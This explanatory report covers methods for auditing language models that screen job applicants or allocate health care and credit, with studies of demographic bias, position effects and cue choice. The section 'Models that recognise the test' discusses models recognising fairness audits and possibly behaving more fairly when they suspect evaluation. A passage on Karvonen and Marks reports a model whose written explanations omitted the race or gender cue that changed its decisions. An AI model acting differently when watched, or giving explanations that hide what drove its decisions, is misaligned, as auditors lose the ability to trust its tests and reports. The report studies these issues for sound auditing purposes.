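In the first example, the right-hand side is 3 × 1/3, or 1. The gaps for one to five places are 33, 67, 33, 0 and −33 points, which add up to 100 points, also 1. So the rank-biserial correlation summarises the gap over every possible quota. This is useful to a developer who does not know how many people a customer will select, but an employer knows its own quota and should calculate the gap at that number.

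### Thresholds and tied scores

Some employers accept everyone above a fixed score instead of filling a fixed number of places. The choice of threshold can then reverse the result, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They studied real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, using the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. GPT-3.5 read the CV and a transcript of the interview, then rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers calculated impact ratios for three thresholds.

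| Lowest rating accepted | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Women selected more often than men | Black and Hispanic applicants selected more often than white applicants |
| 4 | Near parity | White applicants selected more often |
| 3 | Near parity | Near parity |

The estimates at the higher thresholds are imprecise, so the reversal for race could be partly due to chance. We also cannot tell from these ratios how much of a gap comes from the model's treatment of a group and how much from real differences in qualifications. But a vendor with these results could truthfully report an advantage for either white or Black applicants, depending on the threshold it chose.

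The parity at a threshold of 3 is not very reassuring, because almost everyone passed. If 95% of applicants pass and the two groups are the same size, the impact ratio cannot fall below 0.9, even if every rejected applicant is from one group. At lenient thresholds, it is better to compare rejection rates as well.

A score threshold chosen for one model cannot simply be reused for another. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four recent open-weight models judge 210 CVs with both a score out of 100 and a yes-or-no decision. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The yes-or-no decisions also hid large differences in scores. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every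 time. An audit of its decisions would show no effect, but an employer with few interview places would probably reject the weaker version.

Trivial differences between CVs can matter at the top of a ranking. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 41 equally qualified versions of a CV for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, varying only details such as languages and hobbies. A model that ignored these details would give every version the same score, so every group would reach the top score for every job. Across 18 models, groups reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs on average, and the best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points. If one group reached the top score for 33% of jobs and another for 27%, and only top scorers got interviews, the impact ratio would be 0.82.

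*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used the same top-score measure on nine smaller open-weight models in an Australian setting. The confidence intervals were very wide, and the order of the groups changed unpredictably between models. The paper also found that any common difference in average score between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. A difference that small could still decide who gets an interview if the scores are close enough, but the paper's data cannot show whether it does.

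Coarse scores produce ties. If 25 of 100 applicants get the top score of 5 and there are ten interviews, the employer's tie-breaking rule decides who gets them, so an audit has to use the same rule.

### One at a time, in pairs or in a list

An employer can have the model score each candidate separately, choose between candidates two at a time, or rank the whole list. These methods can produce different rankings of the same people.

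Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and one in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the AAVE versions less favourably even when each tweet appeared alone, and the gaps mostly grew when both versions appeared together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%.

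The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side ratings the gap grew for eight. A developer who tested the fix only on single tweets would have missed the increase. However, the study measured ratings of tweets and involved no actual hiring decisions. Side-by-side comparison also did not consistently increase the gap in other versions of Llama unless the prompt named the dialects.

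Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found a similar contrast in hiring. He asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for 700 job descriptions, then swapped the names on the two CVs and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, the women's scores averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher. If scores were normally distributed, that difference would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs, so direct comparison does seem to have increased the preference, but only by about four percentage points.

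Research on models that judge text suggests the same. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that pairwise comparison strengthened models' preferences for superficial features such as length and an authoritative tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores.

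It is less clear that the method changes which group benefits. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models assessed requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find it. Its hiring data rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but its ranking tests in lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

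### The order of candidates

A candidate's position in the prompt often affects selection more than their demographic group does. The models Rozado tested chose the first of two candidates 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favored the first candidate. The impact ratio was 0.57 for second candidates and 0.76 for men. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage for the first candidate in lists of four. It was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect in their rankings, although the difference could be due to chance.

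Roy and colleagues found the opposite bias, toward later candidates. All four of their models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The researchers also tested lists of four candidates in all 24 orders, and the strongest candidate did best when listed last. An employer therefore cannot correct for position by assuming the first candidate always has the advantage.

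Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to the order of CVs, but standard fine-tuning may not be enough. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested models by moving the matching CV to different positions in a list of 15. A model with standard fine-tuning on such lists remained highly sensitive to position. Changing how the model encodes position and relates the CVs to each other made its performance much more stable.

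Researchers usually deal with position effects by testing both orders and averaging the results. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a name, but it can hide what happens to applicants when an employer runs only one order. Position also creates group disparities when the order is related to group membership, as it could be if applicants are listed by arrival time or alphabetically by surname. An employer who wants to rank applicants in lists should at least shuffle the lists and combine several runs.

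### When the model must choose

Letting the model declare a tie can matter as much as the order. Chen and Xiao compared CVs that included a section on activities and interests with the same CVs without it. When they forbade ties, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, far below the 0.8 warning level. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared. They call the 0.39 ratio spurious because the models strongly favoured the first CV and preferred CVs with a neutral activities section to any that signalled ethnicity.

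An employer with one place has to choose someone. If it forbids ties, the model's arbitrary preferences decide between equal candidates, and a disparity found in a forced-choice test would also affect real applicants. Allowing ties and drawing lots would prevent this. Castleman and colleagues found that forcing a choice between equally qualified candidates led several models to select white men least often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences.

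Pairwise choices must also form a consistent ranking. If a model picks Ana over Ben, Ben over Carl and Carl over Ana, there is no best candidate, and the winner may depend on which pair the software compares first. Scoring each candidate separately avoids these cycles and the influence of other candidates in the prompt, so it is a better default for large pools. However, it produces more ties, and a close final decision may still call for a direct comparison. The audit should use whichever method the employer will use.

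### A procedure for measuring the gap

Suppose the hospital group receives 100 applications each month, half from each of two groups, and selects 20 of those applicants for interviews. It could measure the gap in five steps.

1. **Rebuild the real pools.** Use past applications, including weak ones, with the same monthly batches, prompt, order of candidates and rule for ties. An employer without enough records could start from *PopResume* (2026), a dataset of CVs designed to represent the population. Changing the names on real CVs can help isolate the model's effect, though the result will depend on the choice of cue. Analyse each job separately, because opposite gaps in two jobs can cancel out.
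2. **Draw many pools.** Sample 100 applicants at a time, run the complete selection and record who gets an interview. Repeat some runs with the same applicants to see how much the model's own variability changes the result.
3. **Vary the quota.** Calculate selection rates, the impact ratio and the equal opportunity gap at 20 places, then at 10, 15, 25 and 30. If the gap changes direction at 15 places, a budget cut could reverse the finding.
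4. **Calculate confidence intervals.** Resample the applicants and jobs, because extra simulated rounds add no new people. The 1,800 rounds in the CV experiment by Cyberey and colleagues used only 24 different CVs, and a million rounds would reveal nothing about how the models treat other CVs.
5. **Plant a known gap.** Lower one group's rankings by a set amount and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions, but could not clearly detect gaps of 0.05 or 0.10.

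The hospital group could learn very little from one month of results. Even if group membership had no effect, chance would produce a split of 14 interviews to 6, or a more uneven one, in about one month in 12. A 14-to-6 split would give an impact ratio of 0.43. Over a year of 1,200 applications, the gap in selection rates due to chance would usually be within about 4.5 percentage points.

An estimate can have a narrow interval even when the candidate pool is unrealistic. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses an earlier CV-ranking experiment by selecting the top 50 candidates. It estimates that harm occurred in 54.1% to 56.7% of the screening scenarios, and attributes the remaining uncertainty to limited knowledge of how screening works in practice. For the hospital group, this includes how many interviews it actually offers and whether recruiters follow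 the ranking.

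## Building controlled audits of hiring decisions

If the hospital group finds that it interviews one group of nurses less often than another, the cause could be its model or real differences between the applications. A correspondence audit separates these causes by submitting matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Any consistent difference in the decisions then comes from that signal.

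Economists developed controlled hiring audits to test employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago gave 50% more callbacks to fictitious CVs with typically white names than to those with typically Black names. Language models are much easier to test because an auditor can send a model tens of thousands of applications, and can send the same one twice to see whether the answer changes.

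### How to run an audit

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the economists' design closely. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

**Jobs and qualifications.** Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real entry-level job postings in the US and built a matching education and work history for each candidate. The candidates should include borderline ones, because an audit that uses only excellent CVs can miss gaps between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Mistral-7B accepted at least 98% of applicants described as highly qualified and fewer than 1% of those described as unqualified, whatever their names. Among the "somewhat qualified", it accepted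 53% of white men and 43% of white women.

A controlled audit varies one signal at a time. In each of Gao and colleagues' pairs, only the candidate's name differed. Auditors also need to check that the groups stay matched in every part of the data. Vohra and Ravikiran found that a smaller test of reworded instructions had accidentally given Black names weaker applications. The apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations shrank to 0.01 when they compared the groups on the same applications.

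Randomising the order matters whenever a prompt contains more than one candidate or names more than one group. Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by showing one candidate at a time.

Repeating some calls shows how often a model changes its decision on identical input. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reruns the original CVs unchanged, which it calls a "null counterfactual". If a model changes its decision on 3% of unchanged CVs, it is no evidence of bias that it also changes 3% of its decisions when the names are changed.

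**Count the pairs with different answers.** If the model says "yes" to both candidates or "no" to both, the pair adds nothing to the gap. The estimate is

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

where b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a "yes", c is the number in which only the Black candidate did, and n is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, so the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The model gave both candidates the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

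**Cluster the errors.** Results that share a CV or a job posting are not independent, and an analysis that ignores this will be too confident. If each CV appears m times and results from the same CV have a correlation of ρ, then n results are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 CVs used 40 times each and a correlation of 0.1, 4,000 results are worth only about 816. Gao and colleagues used four pairs per posting, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings. The interval for GPT-3.5 was 1.82 to 2.43 points. If the hospital group sent each of its 1,200 yearly applications under two names, and a similar share of pairs got different answers, its estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 points.

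Audits that run many tests need to correct for false alarms. If an auditor runs independent tests on 14 unbiased models at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. At this threshold, small gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after correction.

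### An audit of 177 occupations

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Twenty had gone through post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and human preferences. The other nine were base models, trained only to continue text.

For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates from US government data on education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A block near the top of each CV stated these three attributes. The model then read the job requirements and two CVs from different candidates, in random order, and had to pick one. With 400 pairs per occupation, each model made 70,800 choices.

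The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as identity, so the researchers separated the effects with a regression:

log(chance of picking i ÷ chance of picking j) = β × difference in group + δ × difference in qualifications + λ × difference in position

The group's advantage is e^β. For women, β was 0.119, so e^β was about 1.13, and the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Between an equally qualified woman and man, this is a split of about 53 to 47.

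| Candidate | Selected, relative to an otherwise identical candidate | Split between equals | Worth about as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 13% more often | 53 to 47 | 12 months of education |
| Black, against white | 8% more often | 52 to 48 | 8 months |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 6% less often | 48 to 52 | 6 months |

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates, but the average effect was a penalty clearly different from zero.

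### What post-training changed

Wang and colleagues also compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large, but the effects in the base models were very small. The table converts their regression estimates into changes in the odds of selection, then into years of education.

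| Group | Base models | After post-training | Base, in years of education | After, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.6% | +13.5% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black candidates | +1.9% | +10.1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8.3% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The last two columns matter because the base models chose almost at random. Post-training made the models' choices depend more on the CVs and increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to a year of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. Relative to grades, those two advantages grew by 40% to 50%, while the disability penalty still shrank.

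The larger penalty for disabled candidates is a real concern because the odds affect applicants. But the comparison mostly shows that a model that follows the task also responds to the identity block. It does not show that post-training made disability more important relative to merit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates do worse because training data on fairness contain less about disability. In the safety part of the post-training data for Olmo 3, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger among texts advocating a group's equality. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by training a model on more balanced data.

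### The comparison with human employers

For human employers, Wang and colleagues mainly used a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020.

| Group | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% more positive responses | Selected 13% more often |
| Black applicants | 32% fewer | 9% more often |
| Disabled applicants | 41% fewer | 6% less often |

The model figure for Black candidates is 9% here because it is an average across models instead of one pooled estimate.

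The direction of the racial gap clearly differs, but the sizes are harder to compare because a human employer could call both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick exactly one. This can greatly affect the measured gap. Among pairs with different answers, GPT-3.5 favored white names by 2.15 to 1, but the gap across all pairs was only 2.12 percentage points.

The comparison also depends on the choice of human study. A large experiment at Fortune 500 companies, which Wang and colleagues used as a check, implies that Black applicants got only about 9% fewer responses. By that benchmark, the models favor Black applicants about as much as the employers disfavored them.

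### Audits that point elsewhere

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Names were independent of qualifications, so the groups should have had equal average scores. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. At a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men.

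VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises the published version of the study, which adds four models. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found an advantage for Black candidates that did not differ significantly between men and women.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, report that most of the models they tested favoured men. They showed six small open-weight models 332,044 job ads from an Indian government portal and asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. The two candidates were described as equally qualified, and the models saw no CVs. The share of ads for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across the six models.

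The researchers then reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt. Averaging the two orders gives a rather different result:

| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
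| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 18% |

Ministral looked like the model most biased against women, but its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the titles. After averaging, three models favour women, two favour men and one favours neither, so the conflict with Wang and colleagues is much smaller than the headline suggests.

The study also found that a model can choose men and women equally often and still steer them towards different jobs. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model to choose women for half of the ads, most still chose women for lower-paid jobs. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9% less than those for which it chose men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%.

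### Testing the explanations

These audits differ in several ways at once:

| Audit | Cue | Task | Result for women | Result for Black candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated identity | Pick one of two CVs | Favoured | Favoured |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Name | Score one CV | Favoured | Black men mostly penalised |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Accept or reject one profile | GPT-3.5 favoured men; most later models favoured women | GPT-3.5 favoured white names; later models favoured Black names or neither |
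| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | "Mr." or "Ms." | Pick a title, with no CV | Depends on model and order | Not tested |

One possible explanation is the age of the models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white and male candidates, while none of the later models significantly favoured either. But they tested only one model from before 2024, so the trend depends heavily on that model. Age also cannot explain why audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with each other. It favoured men by 1.92 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' audit but favoured women in An and colleagues' audit, although both used names as the cue. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two CV audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

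The question format could also matter, since An and colleagues asked for scores and Wang and colleagues required a choice. But when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings with rankings in hiring, the gap between Black and white candidates differed by only 0.01 standard deviations, though a modest difference is still possible (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike Wang and colleagues' forced choices.

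The way each study signaled race therefore remains a plausible explanation for the difference. Wang and colleagues stated each applicant's race, while An and colleagues left the model to infer it from a name. Repeating Wang and colleagues' study with names, ideally using the same models and both kinds of question, would test this directly.

### How much the cue matters

The best evidence on demographic cues comes from research on advice to users, a question of first-person fairness. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million prompts. The user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone has broken the law. The right answer does not depend on race or gender.

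The researchers signalled identity with a name, African American Vernacular English, past dialogue or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". They first asked each question without a cue, then measured how much each cue changed the answer. They also checked whether two cues changed the answers to the same questions in the same way.

The changes had an average correlation of about 0.66 when two different cues signalled the same race, but the correlation was about 0.98 when the same cue signalled different races. Adding a Black name therefore had very similar effects to adding a white name, but often not to rewriting the question in dialect.

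These correlations do not show that the models treated the groups equally. If a model suggested $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between groups could still be perfect. Noise may also explain part of the difference between the name and dialect correlations, because noisier measurements have lower correlations. For each race, the researchers averaged each question over 100 names from each list but had only one dialect version of it.

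The comparison of outcomes matters more directly to an auditor. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. An audit using a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

### What a cue carries with it

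No cue changes only the applicant's group:

| Cue | What else it can convey |
|---|---|
| Name | Social class, age and how foreign the name sounds |
| College | Prestige and region |
| Dialect | Formality, region, class and a different sentence structure |
| Stated identity | A hint that the identity is relevant to the task |
| Past dialogue | The topics, length and style of earlier messages |

Names are a realistic cue because nearly every application has one, but the model may not connect a name with the intended group. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 different cues that a user was Black and asked it to guess the user's race. It guessed "Black" 99% of the time when the user's identity was stated, but only 9% to 36% of the time when the cue was a name, depending on the list of names. It did so 10% of the time for dialect and less than 2% for past dialogue. If an audit with names finds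 no gap, the model may be fair to Black applicants or may not have inferred that they were Black.

Dialect can affect a model's decisions even when the model doesn't guess the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have reacted to the grammar itself. An auditor testing for racial discrimination would treat this as a confounding factor, but an applicant who writes in that dialect suffers the same loss whether the model reacts to grammar or to race.

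A stated identity is the clearest signal and the easiest to control. But CVs rarely include one, and a model may treat the statement as a request to take identity into account. Wang and colleagues' results therefore apply best to systems that give the model this information, for example from an equal opportunities form.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models. They tested for differences by age, gender and race across eight tasks, for 24 tests per cue. Stating the identity in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them. Putting a name in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, produced them in one. Conversations written by real people produced differences in nine, and another cue matched the pattern exactly in only two of those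 nine.

Weeber and colleagues found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, since Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compared the changes that cues caused. Answers vary much more between questions than between cues, so they remain highly correlated even if a cue changes some of them. Weeber and colleagues also used only five conversations per group, so some of the differences may come from what those particular people discussed.

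### Adding a real company to the prompt

An audit with good cues can still use an unrealistic prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that told models to avoid bias, and found almost no gap. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

When the prompt included Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of a similar size.

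Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer with few interview slots would probably include an instruction like that, so an audit that omits it could miss the gap.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either as a reason in its written explanations. Reviewing a model's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its decisions on CVs that differ only in that signal.

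Removing names may not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mainly white one. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Differences in the colleges' prestige could have contributed to this gap, but race probably did too. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal activity that corresponded to race, which they had located using separate data.

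The models in this study are now old, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in newer models, but their prompts were minimal and did not describe an employer. Their result is encouraging for those conditions, but an employer would still need to test its own prompt.

### Models that recognise the test

A model might behave more fairly if it can tell that someone is testing it for discrimination. Many audits make the test easy to recognize by showing the model several applications that differ only in the name. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% did.

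The wording of the question strongly affected these results. When "a test of fairness" was one of five options, models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of sets with no difference in race or gender, so the option itself probably prompted the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *EvalDetectBench* that prompts which reveal recognition well in one model can perform near chance in another.

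It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's hiring decisions. In the obvious tests, models gave every candidate the same rank. The simplest explanation is that the candidates had identical qualifications and the instructions allowed ties. The equal ranks could also be an attempt to look fair, but models gave them even when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

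*Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a different kind of bias, in which a model's own values influence its answers. In one task, adding a note that the model was being evaluated greatly reduced this bias. Without the note, most models rarely showed clear signs of suspecting a test. An auditor could repeat this experiment in hiring by running a disguised audit with and without such a note. If the gap shrinks with the note, audits that models recognise as tests probably understate the problem.

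### A checklist for judging an audit

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did the auditors use the employer's own prompt? | A short generic prompt with no company details or limit on places |
| Were there enough borderline candidates? | The model accepts or rejects almost everyone |
| Did anything besides the group change? | One group's CVs are longer, more formal or better qualified |
| Did they try more than one cue? | Only names, or one average that combines all the cues |
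| Did they report each order separately? | A single fixed order of candidates or groups |
| Did they rerun unchanged applications? | No estimate of how often decisions change by chance |
| How many different CVs, jobs and names were there? | Millions of calls based on a dozen CVs, with no clustering |
| Which comparisons did they plan in advance? | A few significant gaps from dozens of uncorrected tests |
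| How small a gap could they have detected? | "No bias found", with no confidence interval or planted gap |
| Is the gap in terms of people selected? | Only a ratio from forced choices or a difference in average scores |
| Could the model easily recognise the test? | Identical applications side by side under different names |
| Does the conclusion go beyond the signal tested? | A claim of overall fairness, although matched CVs cannot reveal a penalty for career breaks that are more common in one group |

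## Measuring allocation in health care, credit and public services

Researchers auditing hiring can assume that an applicant's race or gender is irrelevant to the job and that every applicant wants the interview. These assumptions often fail in health care, credit and public services. One group may need more care than another, and people can be harmed by receiving too much as well as too little, for example when they have an unnecessary operation or get a loan they cannot repay. However, these fields sometimes have a correct answer to compare a decision with. Doctors can find out whether a patient with chest pain was having a heart attack, but nobody knows how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

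A tester needs two error rates. The under-provision rate is the share of people in need who do not get the good. The over-provision rate is the share of people not in need who get it. If "qualified" is replaced with "in need" in the definition of the equal opportunity gap, that gap is the same size as the difference between two groups' under-provision rates.

### Equal referral rates, unequal missed cases

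Suppose a model decides which emergency patients see a doctor immediately, and 1,000 patients arrive from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 200 | 100 |
| Patients referred | 150 | 150 |
| Urgent patients referred | 140 | 90 |
| Under-provision: urgent patients missed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Over-provision: non-urgent patients referred | 10 of 800 (1%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |

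The referral rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an urgent patient in group A is three times as likely to be missed as one in group B. Better predictions alone could not fix this, because group A has 200 urgent patients and only 150 referrals. Referring 200 people from group A and 100 from group B would take no more of the doctors' time and could reach every urgent patient.

Swapping the group label might not reveal the problem. If staff had no interpreter for many patients in group A, the notes on those patients could leave out important symptoms. A matched test would still show no bias, because the model would give the same answer with either label.

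The missed-case rate also depends on who recorded the need. Suppose nurses had wrongly marked 40 of the 60 missed patients in group A as non-urgent. The records would then show 20 missed cases out of 160, or 12.5%, close to group B's 10%. The care programmes that Jacobs and Wallach describe showed that past spending has the same weakness as a measure of need.

### When a label swap is a fair test

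In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assumed that race and sex should never change a patient's triage level, because the US triage guidelines have no explicit rules about either. They acknowledge that sex in particular can justify a different decision. For example, severe abdominal pain could be a sign of ectopic pregnancy in some patients but not others.

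In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) removed records that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes some of the cases where a model is most likely to misjudge a need that differs by gender. For those cases, clinicians could decide the correct answer for each version of the record, and the tester could then compare the model's errors between versions.

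Label swaps are easier to defend in lending. US lenders may not use race in their decisions, so changing the stated race should not change the model's answer.

### Too much care and too little

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic details but the same clinical facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results, which cover more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

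Invasive procedures carry risks, and an unneeded mental health assessment can be demeaning and delay treatment for the real problem. An audit that counted every recommendation as a benefit would miss these harms and conclude that the models favoured Black and unhoused patients. The imaging result is harder to interpret without knowing who needed a scan, because the models could be recommending too many scans for rich patients or too few for everyone else.

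A model can assign too little care in one place and too much in another. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o's triage levels with those in hospital records. With a simple prompt, it rated 32% of US patients as less urgent than the nurse had and 11% as more urgent. On Korean records, it rated 13% as less urgent and 35% as more urgent. The labels differ in quality, since the US ones are nurses' initial decisions and the Korean ones come from a later expert consensus. Adding 40 similar past cases to the prompt cut under-triage of the US patients to 14% but raised over-triage to 18%.

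Lee and colleagues then took a US sample of 205 patients and made 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed patients with too little data, 2,280 versions remained. On a scale where 1 is the most urgent, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Five of the seven models showed significant differences by race. The paper's text describes white men as the lowest priority in every model, but its figures show this for only three of the seven, including one tie.

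These averages do not show which patients the models triaged wrongly, because the researchers did not compare each version with a correct triage level. GPT-4o mini could have been overestimating urgency for some patients, underestimating it for others, or both. Another model, o3-mini, showed no significant differences by race or sex, but in the accuracy test it rated 43% of US patients as less urgent than the nurse had.

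The models in both studies are now old. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports similarly mixed errors in three Chinese models. One, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women. Testers should not assume that a group will gain or lose across every kind of care.

### Summaries of care records

A model can influence who gets care without making any decisions, because care managers may rely on its summaries. Rickman tested this risk with the records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He used Llama 3 to correct the text of each record and then rewrite it for the other gender, and discarded pairs whose structure no longer matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

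Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in its summaries. Google's Gemma used 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found 18 invented medical terms in nearly 1.6 million checks across all four models, so Gemma's main problem was probably leaving out women's conditions.

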